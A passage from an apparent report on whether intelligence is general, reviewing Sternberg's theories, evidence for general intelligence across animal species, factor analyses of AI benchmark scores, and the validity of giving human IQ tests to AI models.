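Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children in a Kenyan village on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the children used about once a week on themselves or others. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to score lower on vocabulary tests. Knowledge of the medicines was unrelated to scores on a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers thought that some families encouraged schoolwork and others encouraged village skills, so children tended to learn one at the expense of the other.

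This result is an exception to the pattern of positive correlations if knowledge of medicines counts as an ability. It shows that what a community teaches can affect how skills correlate, but not that the children who knew the medicines best would have been slow to learn vocabulary if their families had encouraged them to. The lack of any relation between knowledge of medicines and abstract reasoning is better evidence for Sternberg's theory, though 85 children is a small sample.

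### Adaptive intelligence

Sternberg has since moved further from IQ tests. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) notes that most definitions describe intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment, but argues that general intelligence has little to do with adaptation in the biological sense. People clever enough to invent antibiotics have overused them until they stopped working, and highly intelligent people have built nuclear weapons and the technology that is changing the climate. He thinks they lack what he calls adaptive intelligence.

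Some of this is a claim about ability. Sternberg counts changing one's environment and finding a better one as forms of adaptation, so he does not consider cockroaches especially intelligent, although they have survived for about 300 million years. He also describes Yup'ik children in Alaska who can drive a dog sled for many miles across frozen tundra without obvious landmarks. Most of their teachers would probably die if they tried the same journey. This is clearly a skill that a conventional test would not measure.

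Sternberg's examples of climate change and weapons are different. He considers the objection that greed and short-term thinking cause such problems, and answers that adaptive intelligence "by definition" requires behavior that helps the species or its genes survive. But a definition cannot show that the people responsible lack an ability. Suppose two engineers are equally good at designing factories and predicting the consequences. Both foresee that a new factory will poison a river, but only one refuses to build it. By this definition, the one who refuses has acted with more adaptive intelligence, although the two differ in what they care about rather than in ability.

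Sternberg (2022) largely accepts this distinction in *The Intelligent Attitude*. He argues that intelligence is partly an attitude, and uses "adaptive intelligence" to mean applying information to make the world better for everyone. He had a preliminary questionnaire for the attitude but no data yet showing that it worked. On one item, respondents get a lower score if they say that people can trust their intuitive sense of right and wrong in virtually any situation. This may be a good test of open-mindedness, but it is very different from an ability test.

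The concept of adaptive intelligence mostly concerns values and the use of ability. It may well be more important than IQ for the survival of the species, but it does not limit how capable a person or machine can be. A machine could outperform people at every cognitive task and still have little adaptive intelligence if it used its abilities destructively.

### Better prediction without separate intelligences

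Even a clear gain in prediction would not show that creative and practical intelligence are separate abilities. Suppose two tests measure only *g*, with some error. Each test correlates with *g* at 0.8, and *g* correlates with grades at 0.5. Each test then correlates with grades at 0.4, and the tests correlate with each other at 0.64. One test explains 16% of the variation in grades, but both together explain 19.5%, because two tests measure *g* more accurately than one.

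A new measure can also improve prediction by capturing a trait other than ability, such as conscientiousness. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* reports on 35,446 college graduates who had taken 59 ability tests in high school. Both *g* and conscientiousness helped to predict their college grades, while more specific abilities generally added little. Someone who makes the effort to write two good stories for a long research study may be conscientious as well as creative. The article also cites newer research in which specific abilities added more when they closely matched the outcome, so a creativity test might predict creative work better than it predicts grades.

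Separate factors are not enough to show separate intelligences. In *Measuring Scientific Reasoning for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines*, Sternberg's group found that tasks such as designing experiments formed a different component from SAT scores. But in one analysis, SAT scores also fell on a different component from letter and number series, which are typical IQ tasks, and few people would conclude from this that the SAT measures a separate intelligence.

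The Rainbow results give some support to Sternberg's complaint that conventional tests leave out useful skills, and adding stories or practical problems may well improve predictions a little. The claim that there are three independent intelligences is much stronger, and his own raw correlations of 0.37 to 0.47 contradict it unless one accepts the doubtful correction for format. The first premise of the pluralist argument against superhuman AI needs a claim of this stronger kind.

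## Comparisons of intelligence across animal species

In an essay on The Technium, Kelly names eight animals, including a gorilla, a squirrel, an octopus and a blue whale, and says there is no scientific evidence for ranking them by intelligence. Animals are the closest natural test of whether anyone can rank very different minds. Researchers have had some success ranking primates.

### Individuals and species

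A general factor could describe differences within a species or between species. Within a species, it would mean that a mouse that is good at one task tends to be good at others. Across species, it would mean that species whose members do well on average at one task tend to do well on average at others. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the within-species factor *g* and the cross-species factor *G*.

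Kelly's challenge is about *G*, the tendency of species that do better on one task to do better on others. *G* neither implies nor follows from *g*, the same tendency among individuals of one species. Suppose three macaques score 7, 8 and 9 for memory and 9, 8 and 7 for using tools, while three lemurs score 2, 3 and 4 for memory and 4, 3 and 2 for using tools. Within each species, the animals with better memories are worse with tools, but macaques average 8 on both tasks and lemurs average 3.

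### Mice, birds and chimpanzees

Matzel and colleagues (2003) provided some of the best-known evidence for *g* in animals. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later review by the same group, they gave 56 genetically varied mice five learning tasks, including telling odors apart, finding their way around and learning to fear a signal. Scores on all five tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation in scores between the mice.

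The 38% is less impressive than it looks, because the first component of five completely unrelated tasks would still account for at least 20% of the variance, and with only 56 mice, chance would typically raise this to nearly 30%. A figure of 38% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.22 between tasks, weaker than is usual for human ability tests.

Later experiments make it less likely that the factor was merely boldness or fitness. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 43 mice in which general learning ability was unrelated to overall activity, physical characteristics or direct measures of fear. Mice that explored more tended to learn better, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning.

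Not every mouse study found a general factor. In a 2003 study of 60 mice, the first factor accounted for only 19% of the variance. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier et al., 2020) reports an average of only about 0.19 across 555 correlations from animal studies. If animals have a general factor, it is usually weak.

*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that most bird species tested so far have given results like those for mice and humans, with song sparrows as an exception. Some of the bird samples are tiny, though. In a study of 16 New Zealand robins, the first component of six tasks accounted for 34% of the variance, which is about what unrelated tasks would produce in a sample that small.

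Whether researchers find *g* in chimpanzees depends partly on how they analyze the data. Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees and found two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks, but no *g*. Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees a similar set of tests and found *g*, but it seemed to disappear when they used varimax rotation, which forces factors to be uncorrelated.

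### Ranking the primates

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) combined published laboratory studies covering 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) and nine kinds of problem. In one, an animal had to work a piece of food off a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing it away. In another, it had to remember where an experimenter had hidden a reward.

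Deaner and colleagues gave each genus one overall score, and also allowed it to be unusually good or bad at a particular kind of problem. The overall scores correctly predicted which genus did better in 194 of 229 comparisons, or 85%, where guessing would get about half right. Allowing for particular strengths and weaknesses did not improve the predictions. A table in Burkart and colleagues' review wrongly describes the 85% as a share of variance. The scores would probably be less accurate on new tests, because the researchers calculated them from the same comparisons that they then predicted.

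The great apes clearly outperformed every other group, but the ranking of the other groups was much less certain. Old World monkeys seemed to do better than prosimians, the group that includes lemurs, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, studied behavior outside standard laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behavior, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and took reports of deception from an earlier collection. They corrected for scientists studying some species far more than others. Across 62 species, a single component accounted for 65% of the variance in these five measures, and the ten correlations between them averaged about 0.6.

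| Group | Examples | Average score on the general component |
|---|---|---|
| Apes (not including humans) | Chimpanzees, orangutans | 1.55 |
| Old World monkeys | Macaques, baboons | −0.02 |
| New World monkeys | Capuchins, spider monkeys | −0.26 |
| Prosimians | Lemurs, lorises | −0.48 |

The apes' lead was statistically significant, but the differences among the other three groups were not. The groups' scores overlapped, and how closely a genus was related to humans was a poor guide to its score. Capuchins, for example, scored high although they are more distantly related to us than any Old World monkey. Reader and colleagues concluded that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. This fits a view of intelligence evolving along separate branches much better than one of a single progression towards humans.

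Counting reports can mislead, because people may be quicker to see intelligence in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without the great apes and got equivalent results. But a few other animals may strongly influence the results. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that the three genera that include chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of recorded tool use in primates.

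The agreement between the two studies is more reassuring, because they used very different evidence. Across 18 genera, Reader's scores accounted for 36% of the variation in Deaner's, a correlation of 0.6.

### Species that share ancestors

Related species are not independent data points. Suppose the common ancestor of all apes became good at using tools and, for unrelated reasons, good at deception. If its descendants inherited both abilities, a researcher who treated every ape species as a separate case would count many instances of a combination that evolved only once.

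Researchers usually correct for shared ancestry by comparing branches of the evolutionary tree. They ask, for example, whether the lineage that gained more in tool use after two lineages separated also gained more in deception. When Reader and colleagues made this correction, the general component's share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%, and the loading for deception fell from 0.74 to 0.55. The agreement with Deaner's laboratory scores also fell, from 36% of the variation to 23%. Shared ancestry therefore explains some of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained.

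Primates do not necessarily have one general ability, since several separate abilities may have evolved together, as Deaner and colleagues acknowledge. In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argue that differences in brain size could affect many separate abilities at once, producing *G* without any general intelligence. They propose that *g* instead comes from harmful mutations that impair several abilities in the same animal. They also warn against ranking species, because the abilities that serve an elephant well would not serve a bat.

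### Apes and small children

In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks, such as following a reward as it moved or choosing a suitable tool, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks included learning from a demonstration and working out what someone intended. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than orangutans. The children did far better than both apes on the social tasks.

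The researchers took this as evidence against a general difference in intelligence, because a general advantage should have put the children ahead in both areas. But the children still ranked above both apes on average, since the children did better than the orangutans in both areas, and at least as well as the chimpanzees in one and better in the other. Adult apes might still have been better at particular tasks.

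*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens performed much like great apes on a version of the same test battery. Birds and mammals have been evolving separately for a very long time, so this result is another problem for the idea that animals are more intelligent the more they resemble humans. It also shows that researchers can sometimes compare distantly related species.

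*A Modular Mind?* reanalyzed the scores of 99 monkeys and apes from seven species on 17 tasks and found no general factor either within or across species. Burkart and colleagues reply that the species may have been too similar in general ability for a general factor across species, *G*, to show, and that the researchers had decided in advance which tasks belonged together. They add that a sample ranging from prosimians to great apes tends to produce a larger general factor than a sample of close relatives. These points are reasonable, but they also limit the usefulness of *G*, because a factor that appears mainly when lemurs and chimpanzees are in the same sample is little help in ranking gorillas against orangutans.

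In a commentary on the review, some researchers from that study cite Gardner and Sternberg and argue that several broad abilities would describe differences between species better than *g* does. They do not claim that these abilities are independent, so their view is closer to Horn's than to Gardner's. Burkart and colleagues themselves think animal minds combine general abilities with specialized ones.

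Closely related species can differ in how well they solve at least some problems. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that Sumatran orangutans solved problems better than Bornean orangutans living in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatran animals were also more cautious and less rough with the equipment, so temperament may explain part of their advantage.

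### Tests that favor one species

An animal can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In the Morris water maze, researchers put a rat or mouse into a pool, where it must learn to find a platform hidden under the surface. Mice are worse at this than rats. But *Rodent models in neuroscience research* explains that wild rats often live near water and swim a lot, whereas mice avoid water when they can. In a similar maze on dry land, researchers found no difference between rats and mice.

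Even within a species, differences in motivation can be mistaken for differences in intelligence. Female marmosets and tamarins have done better than males at solving problems, but the females are also more interested in food, while the males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the animals were paying attention, the males did just as well.

Small details of a test matter too. If a monkey has to remember which of two cups hides food, it can be right half the time by guessing, so it has little reason to make an effort. With more cups, guessing works less often and monkeys show better memories. In one of the studies that Deaner and colleagues used, macaques beat chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, contrary to the usual pattern. The objects were inside clear plastic bins, which later research found very distracting for some species.

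Researchers can reduce these problems with tasks such as reversal learning. An animal first learns, for example, that choosing a green circle brings food and choosing a white one does not. The experimenter then switches the reward to the white circle and measures how quickly the animal adapts. Every animal has to master the first rule before the switch, so weak eyesight or clumsy hands should matter less. Deaner and colleagues also had the advantage of studying primates, most of which rely heavily on vision and can handle objects well. But none of their nine kinds of task was social, and they could not rule out that their scores measured only how well primates think about what they see.

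### Kelly's eight animals

These primate studies include only one of Kelly's eight animals, the gorilla, so he is right that there is no good evidence for ranking all eight. But he goes too far when he says that "we have no measurement" of general intelligence in animals. Researchers had published two such measures for primates years before his essay, and the two roughly agreed.

Nobody knows how most of the eight animals compare, because it is hard to imagine a fair test that both an octopus and a blue whale could take. This lack of evidence does not prove that no ranking exists. Kelly's squirrel example is a better argument against one. He gives no source for his claim about squirrels' memory for acorns, but some birds that store food have unusually good spatial memories, and this skill typically does not extend to other problems. If a squirrel has even one ability of this kind that a gorilla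 lacks, the gorilla does not dominate it, however much better the gorilla is at everything else. Reader and colleagues' five measures could not have detected such an exception, because none tested spatial memory.

Good evidence therefore supports a partial ranking of primates, mainly the placing of great apes above the rest, but none supports a single ranking of all animals. An AI system shares no ancestors with people and has very different senses, if it has any, so comparing it with a person is in some ways more like comparing an octopus with a gorilla than comparing a chimpanzee with an orangutan. Unlike an octopus, an AI system can take many of the same written tests as a person, even if those tests are not equally fair to both.

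## Statistical analysis of AI benchmark scores

Researchers can apply factor analysis to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, as a test. If models that score higher than others on one benchmark also tend to score higher on the rest, the benchmarks share an AI general factor.

The fourth premise of the pluralist argument is that machine intelligence is plural, like human intelligence. Yet benchmark scores correlate across models even more strongly than ability tests do across people. Strong correlations can arise without any general ability, however, because companies build each model to outdo earlier ones, often from similar materials.

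### One factor or three

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and core language modeling (skill at predicting the next piece of a text).

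The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with the reasoning factor and 0.43 with the language modeling factor, and larger models tended to score higher on all three. But models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which looks like the trade-offs Kelly expects. The evidence is thin, because 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fit the scores poorly.

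Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one large general factor in language models' test scores. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed those that seemed too similar to others, which left 591. Scores on their 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human ability tests. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They had expected to find four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model beneath the general factor, but that four-ability model failed, and they found only a combined factor for knowledge and reading.

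Ilić and Gignac's battery of 12 tests was much narrower than a good human one. Nine of the tests came from a single large multiple-choice exam, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Measurement error weakens correlations between human tests, but these tests had unusually little of it because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

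Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and also found one factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

The one-factor and three-factor findings can be compatible, because the same scores can reflect both a large general factor and several distinct abilities, as with the verbal and spatial tests in the earlier example. None of these studies found that the abilities of AI models were generally unrelated.

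### Krakauer's declining factor

Krakauer asked whether the AI general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete results on a core battery of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores.

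He then dropped the science benchmark and analyzed the remaining four separately for each period.

| Period | Models | Share of variance for the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, because these models were especially good at hard problems.

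Four models are far too few to show this, as he acknowledges. He shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in one shuffle out of 20, and it would reach that level much more often with only four models. A figure of 64% would therefore not be surprising even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, so it is weak evidence of any change.

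The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on seven or eight models for each figure. Krakauer attributes it to companies starting to specialize. It could also be a ceiling effect, because the best models were approaching full marks on the older benchmarks, as able people do on an easy test.

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills after removing the general factor, which is the first component of the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but most of this result is an artifact of the method. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this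 makes the correlations average about −1/4 even if there are no trade-offs.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Krakauer reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs, while eight have 28. He gives the range of correlations as 0.42 to 0.96, but a chart of a partly different set of benchmarks includes a correlation of 0.04 between coding and a hard test of general knowledge. The general factor would probably look weaker in a battery with more pairs that correlate so weakly.

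### Correlations without a general ability

Later models tend to be better than earlier ones at almost everything, which could create a general factor by itself. In the invented example below, the two models released in 2024 average 40 on each benchmark, and the two released in 2025 average 60.

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Distance from year's average | Coding | Distance from year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
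| A | 2024 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 2024 | 35 | −5 | 35 | −5 |
| C | 2025 | 65 | 5 | 55 | −5 |
| D | 2025 | 55 | −5 | 65 | 5 |

The mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.8, but the whole correlation comes from the difference between the two years. The scores' distances from each year's average have a correlation of 0, so a model that is good at mathematics for its year is no more likely than other models to be good at coding for its year.

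Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its data, but warns that comparing models from different years can inflate such correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank models so far apart in time in a similar order.

Krakauer controlled for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing it lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The study covers only 19 models, but it suggests that steady progress over time explains a fairly small part of the general factor.

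However, release date is a crude measure of what goes into a model. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the small one will usually be worse at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's general factor score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. If two tests each correlated at 0.54 with size and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at only 0.54 × 0.54, or 0.29. Size alone therefore seems too weak to explain an average correlation of 0.73, though models also differ in the amount and quality of their training text.

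Shared training data can produce a factor in benchmark scores if some models absorb more of it than others. A model that absorbed more of the same text would know more about law, medicine and history, even if its general reasoning were no better. If all models had learned exactly the same things from the internet, this knowledge would produce no differences in scores and so no factor.

Many models are also related, because developers often make a new model by modifying an existing one. Ten versions of a strong model and ten of a weak one would produce a very strong general factor from effectively two independent cases. Ilić and Gignac tried to avoid this by removing near-duplicates, but their final step compared the models' names and sizes, which would miss many related models.

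Finally, developers may choose to improve every ability at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" explanation of the general factor from a "contingent" one. Under the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Under the contingent explanation, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models with many skills. Similarly, a school that can afford a good music teacher can usually afford a good chemistry teacher too, although neither helps with the other's subject.

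The same analysis found some evidence for the contingent explanation. In a broader set of benchmarks, the first component accounted for only about half of the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at carrying out long tasks on a computer from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and carry out tasks, which apparently did not make them exceptional at mathematics.

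A better way to separate the two explanations would be to give models a test that their developers had not prepared them for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by giving models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. Overall scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. At most ten models took each test, so neither figure is precise.

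Neither explanation rules out a machine that surpasses people at everything. If the contingent explanation is correct, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, so such a machine would probably cost more and arrive later.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No benchmark works for all models, because old ones become too easy and new ones are too hard for early models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on one scale even if they had not taken the same benchmarks. They used this formula:

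expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimated C at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

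Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit them. The scores of models tested on two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. This makes it possible to compare a model tested only on the first with a model tested only on the second.

The zero point and units of the scale are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every C and every D would change none of the predictions. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with different units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers have no connection with a human average of 100, although they look like IQs. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, which is easier to interpret.

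The index partly avoids Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to arbitrary weights, because nobody decides by hand how much each benchmark counts. But somebody still has to choose the benchmarks. If Epoch added many more coding tests, models that were unusually good at coding would score higher on the index.

The method also assumes that one number captures a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues admit is "of course not the case". They found that the formula predicted scores on most benchmarks well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

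### Models with similar index scores

The unevenness matters most when two models have similar overall scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on an index made only from software engineering benchmarks. Astra's overall lead is not very secure either. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164, presumably because Epoch recalculates the index as it adds results.

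Epoch has also tested models on its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%.

A model can lead the index and still produce work below a professional standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that then led the index. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

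A model can also lead on average and still have an obvious weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Kelly's objection to ranking minds seems fair for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, because their order depends on the choice of benchmarks. It is much less convincing for GPT-4 and GPT-5. As with the primates, a single scale is reliable only when the differences are large.

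### Separate scales for separate demands

In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed an alternative called ADeLe, which measures a model on 18 scales. They first rate how demanding each test question is on each scale. A question about a rare disease might require much specialist knowledge but little reasoning, while a logic puzzle might do the opposite. For each scale, they then estimate the level of demand at which a model succeeds about half the time.

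The *ADELE technical blog* cites the disagreement over whether there is one factor or three as a sign that factor analysis is not yet reliable for AI. It argues that the method needs tests covering most or all relevant aspects of intelligence, that psychologists took decades to develop such tests for people, and that AI may need different ones.

An advantage of ADeLe is that its levels depend on the questions and not on which other models are in the sample. Adding a few weak models to the data can change the first principal component, but a question about a rare disease demands the same knowledge whichever model answers it. Researchers still have to choose the scales and decide how to rate the questions, so the method relies on the kind of judgment that White criticized in Gardner's list of intelligences.

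### People on the models' scale

A general factor among AI models does not show how any of them compares with a person. Correlations do not depend on the average level of the scores, so the factor could be equally strong if every model were worse than a small child or better than any expert.

People and models find different things hard, so adding people to the same scale is not a simple solution. Haznitrama and colleagues report that people solved about 81% of pattern puzzles presented as pictures but only about 44% of similar puzzles made of letters and symbols, though only nine people tried each version. Models tended to do better with text than with pictures.

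The formula behind the Epoch index cannot easily describe both results, because it gives each test a single difficulty. If picture puzzles are easier than text puzzles for people, the formula predicts that they will generally be easier for models too. A scale that works well for comparing models may therefore have no single position for a person. Researchers would then have to compare people and models separately on each kind of task.

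## Giving human intelligence tests to AI systems

In July 2026, several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on an IQ test run by Tracking AI, a website that gives such tests to chatbots. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5 second with 130. By September, NetEase's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了* (2026) had reported an AI score of 151 on a Mensa test, the highest the test allows. A person who scored 136 would rank above about 99% of the population, and one who scored 151 would rank above 99.97%, but it is much less clear what these scores mean for a machine.

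### How a model gets an IQ

An IQ compares one score with the scores of a sample of people:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score in the sample) / standard deviation in the sample

If the people in the sample solve 20 of 35 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a model that solves 32 has an IQ of 100 + 15 × 12/5, or 136. The formula uses only the number of correct answers, so it would also give an IQ to a person who copied from the answer sheet.

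A person's IQ is useful mainly because scores on different ability tests correlate, so a short test gives some information about abilities it does not cover. These correlations come from human data and need not hold for machines. For instance, scores on visual pattern puzzles had almost no correlation with average scores on ordinary benchmarks in the small sample of models studied by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh.

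### Construct validity and measurement invariance

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a strict definition, under which a test is valid only if the attribute being tested exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. They compare giving human tests to AI with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

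A test can be valid for one group and not for another. Measurement invariance is the condition that equal ability gives the same expected score in every group. The psychologist William Meredith's formal version, from 1993, is slightly stronger:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, F is the distribution of scores, ξ is the true level of the ability, y is any level of that ability, and g is the group. The formula means that once we know someone's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score.

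For a single question, Sühr and colleagues use a simple model:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the ability, αᵢ is the expected score at average ability, and εᵢ is noise. An invariant question has the same αᵢ and λᵢ for people and models. If a developer has trained a model on the question, αᵢ will be higher for the model, which will outscore a person of equal ability.

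Their example is a personality test item on which people rate how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave the test to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and open-mindedness explained only about 6%.

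This is a clear failure of invariance, but the comparison is not quite fair. The 470 people had different personalities, whereas the 100 runs came from one model and differed only because of randomness in its answers. That is more like testing one person 100 times, and correlations within a person often differ from correlations between people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is debatable.

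An experiment by Haznitrama and colleagues shows that the same test can measure different abilities in people and in an AI model. Test-takers look for tokens hidden in boxes and try not to reopen boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures that contained no new information. The test therefore measured mostly memory in people but, at least for GPT-5, mostly the ability to read a picture. A person and a model with the same score would not necessarily have equally good working memories.

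### Leaked questions, wording and ceilings

Test questions and their answers may be in a model's training data, so Tracking AI uses two tests, a public one in the style of Mensa Norway's and one it has never published. The score of 136 was on the unpublished test. ifeng's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线* (2026) reports that models had already passed 140 on the public one. The gap might be due to leaked answers or a difference in difficulty.

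Keeping questions secret does not prevent developers from preparing a model for the type of question. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) points out that programmers can work out how to solve a type of IQ puzzle and write the method into a program, as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY. Such a program could get a high score without being able to do anything else. Chollet concludes that tests of general ability in AI should measure how well a system acquires new skills, not how much it already knows.

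Small changes to a question can also matter more for models than for people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the same text puzzles in two formats. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56% when it chose from eight answers and 38.5% when it had to write its own, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%. People scored about the same in both formats, at 43% and 44%.

Models can even give different answers to the same question. On an easy picture version of the box task, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 to test whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or changed slightly.

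Another problem with a score of 151 is that it is the maximum. Two models that answer every question correctly will both get 151, even if one could solve much harder puzzles. Only about 1 person in 3,000 should score that high, so the test's makers would need an enormous sample to check that the score is accurate even for people.

### A flawed case for incompatibility

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) argues that human tests cannot measure AI at all. Reddy tested models on four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model: reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. The models' IQs ranged from 85 for Claude 3 Opus to 121 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5 at 100. Another AI model also graded the answers, and its grades had little relation to scores that counted only exact matches with the expected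 answer. Reddy takes the mismatch as proof that machine intelligence is alien.

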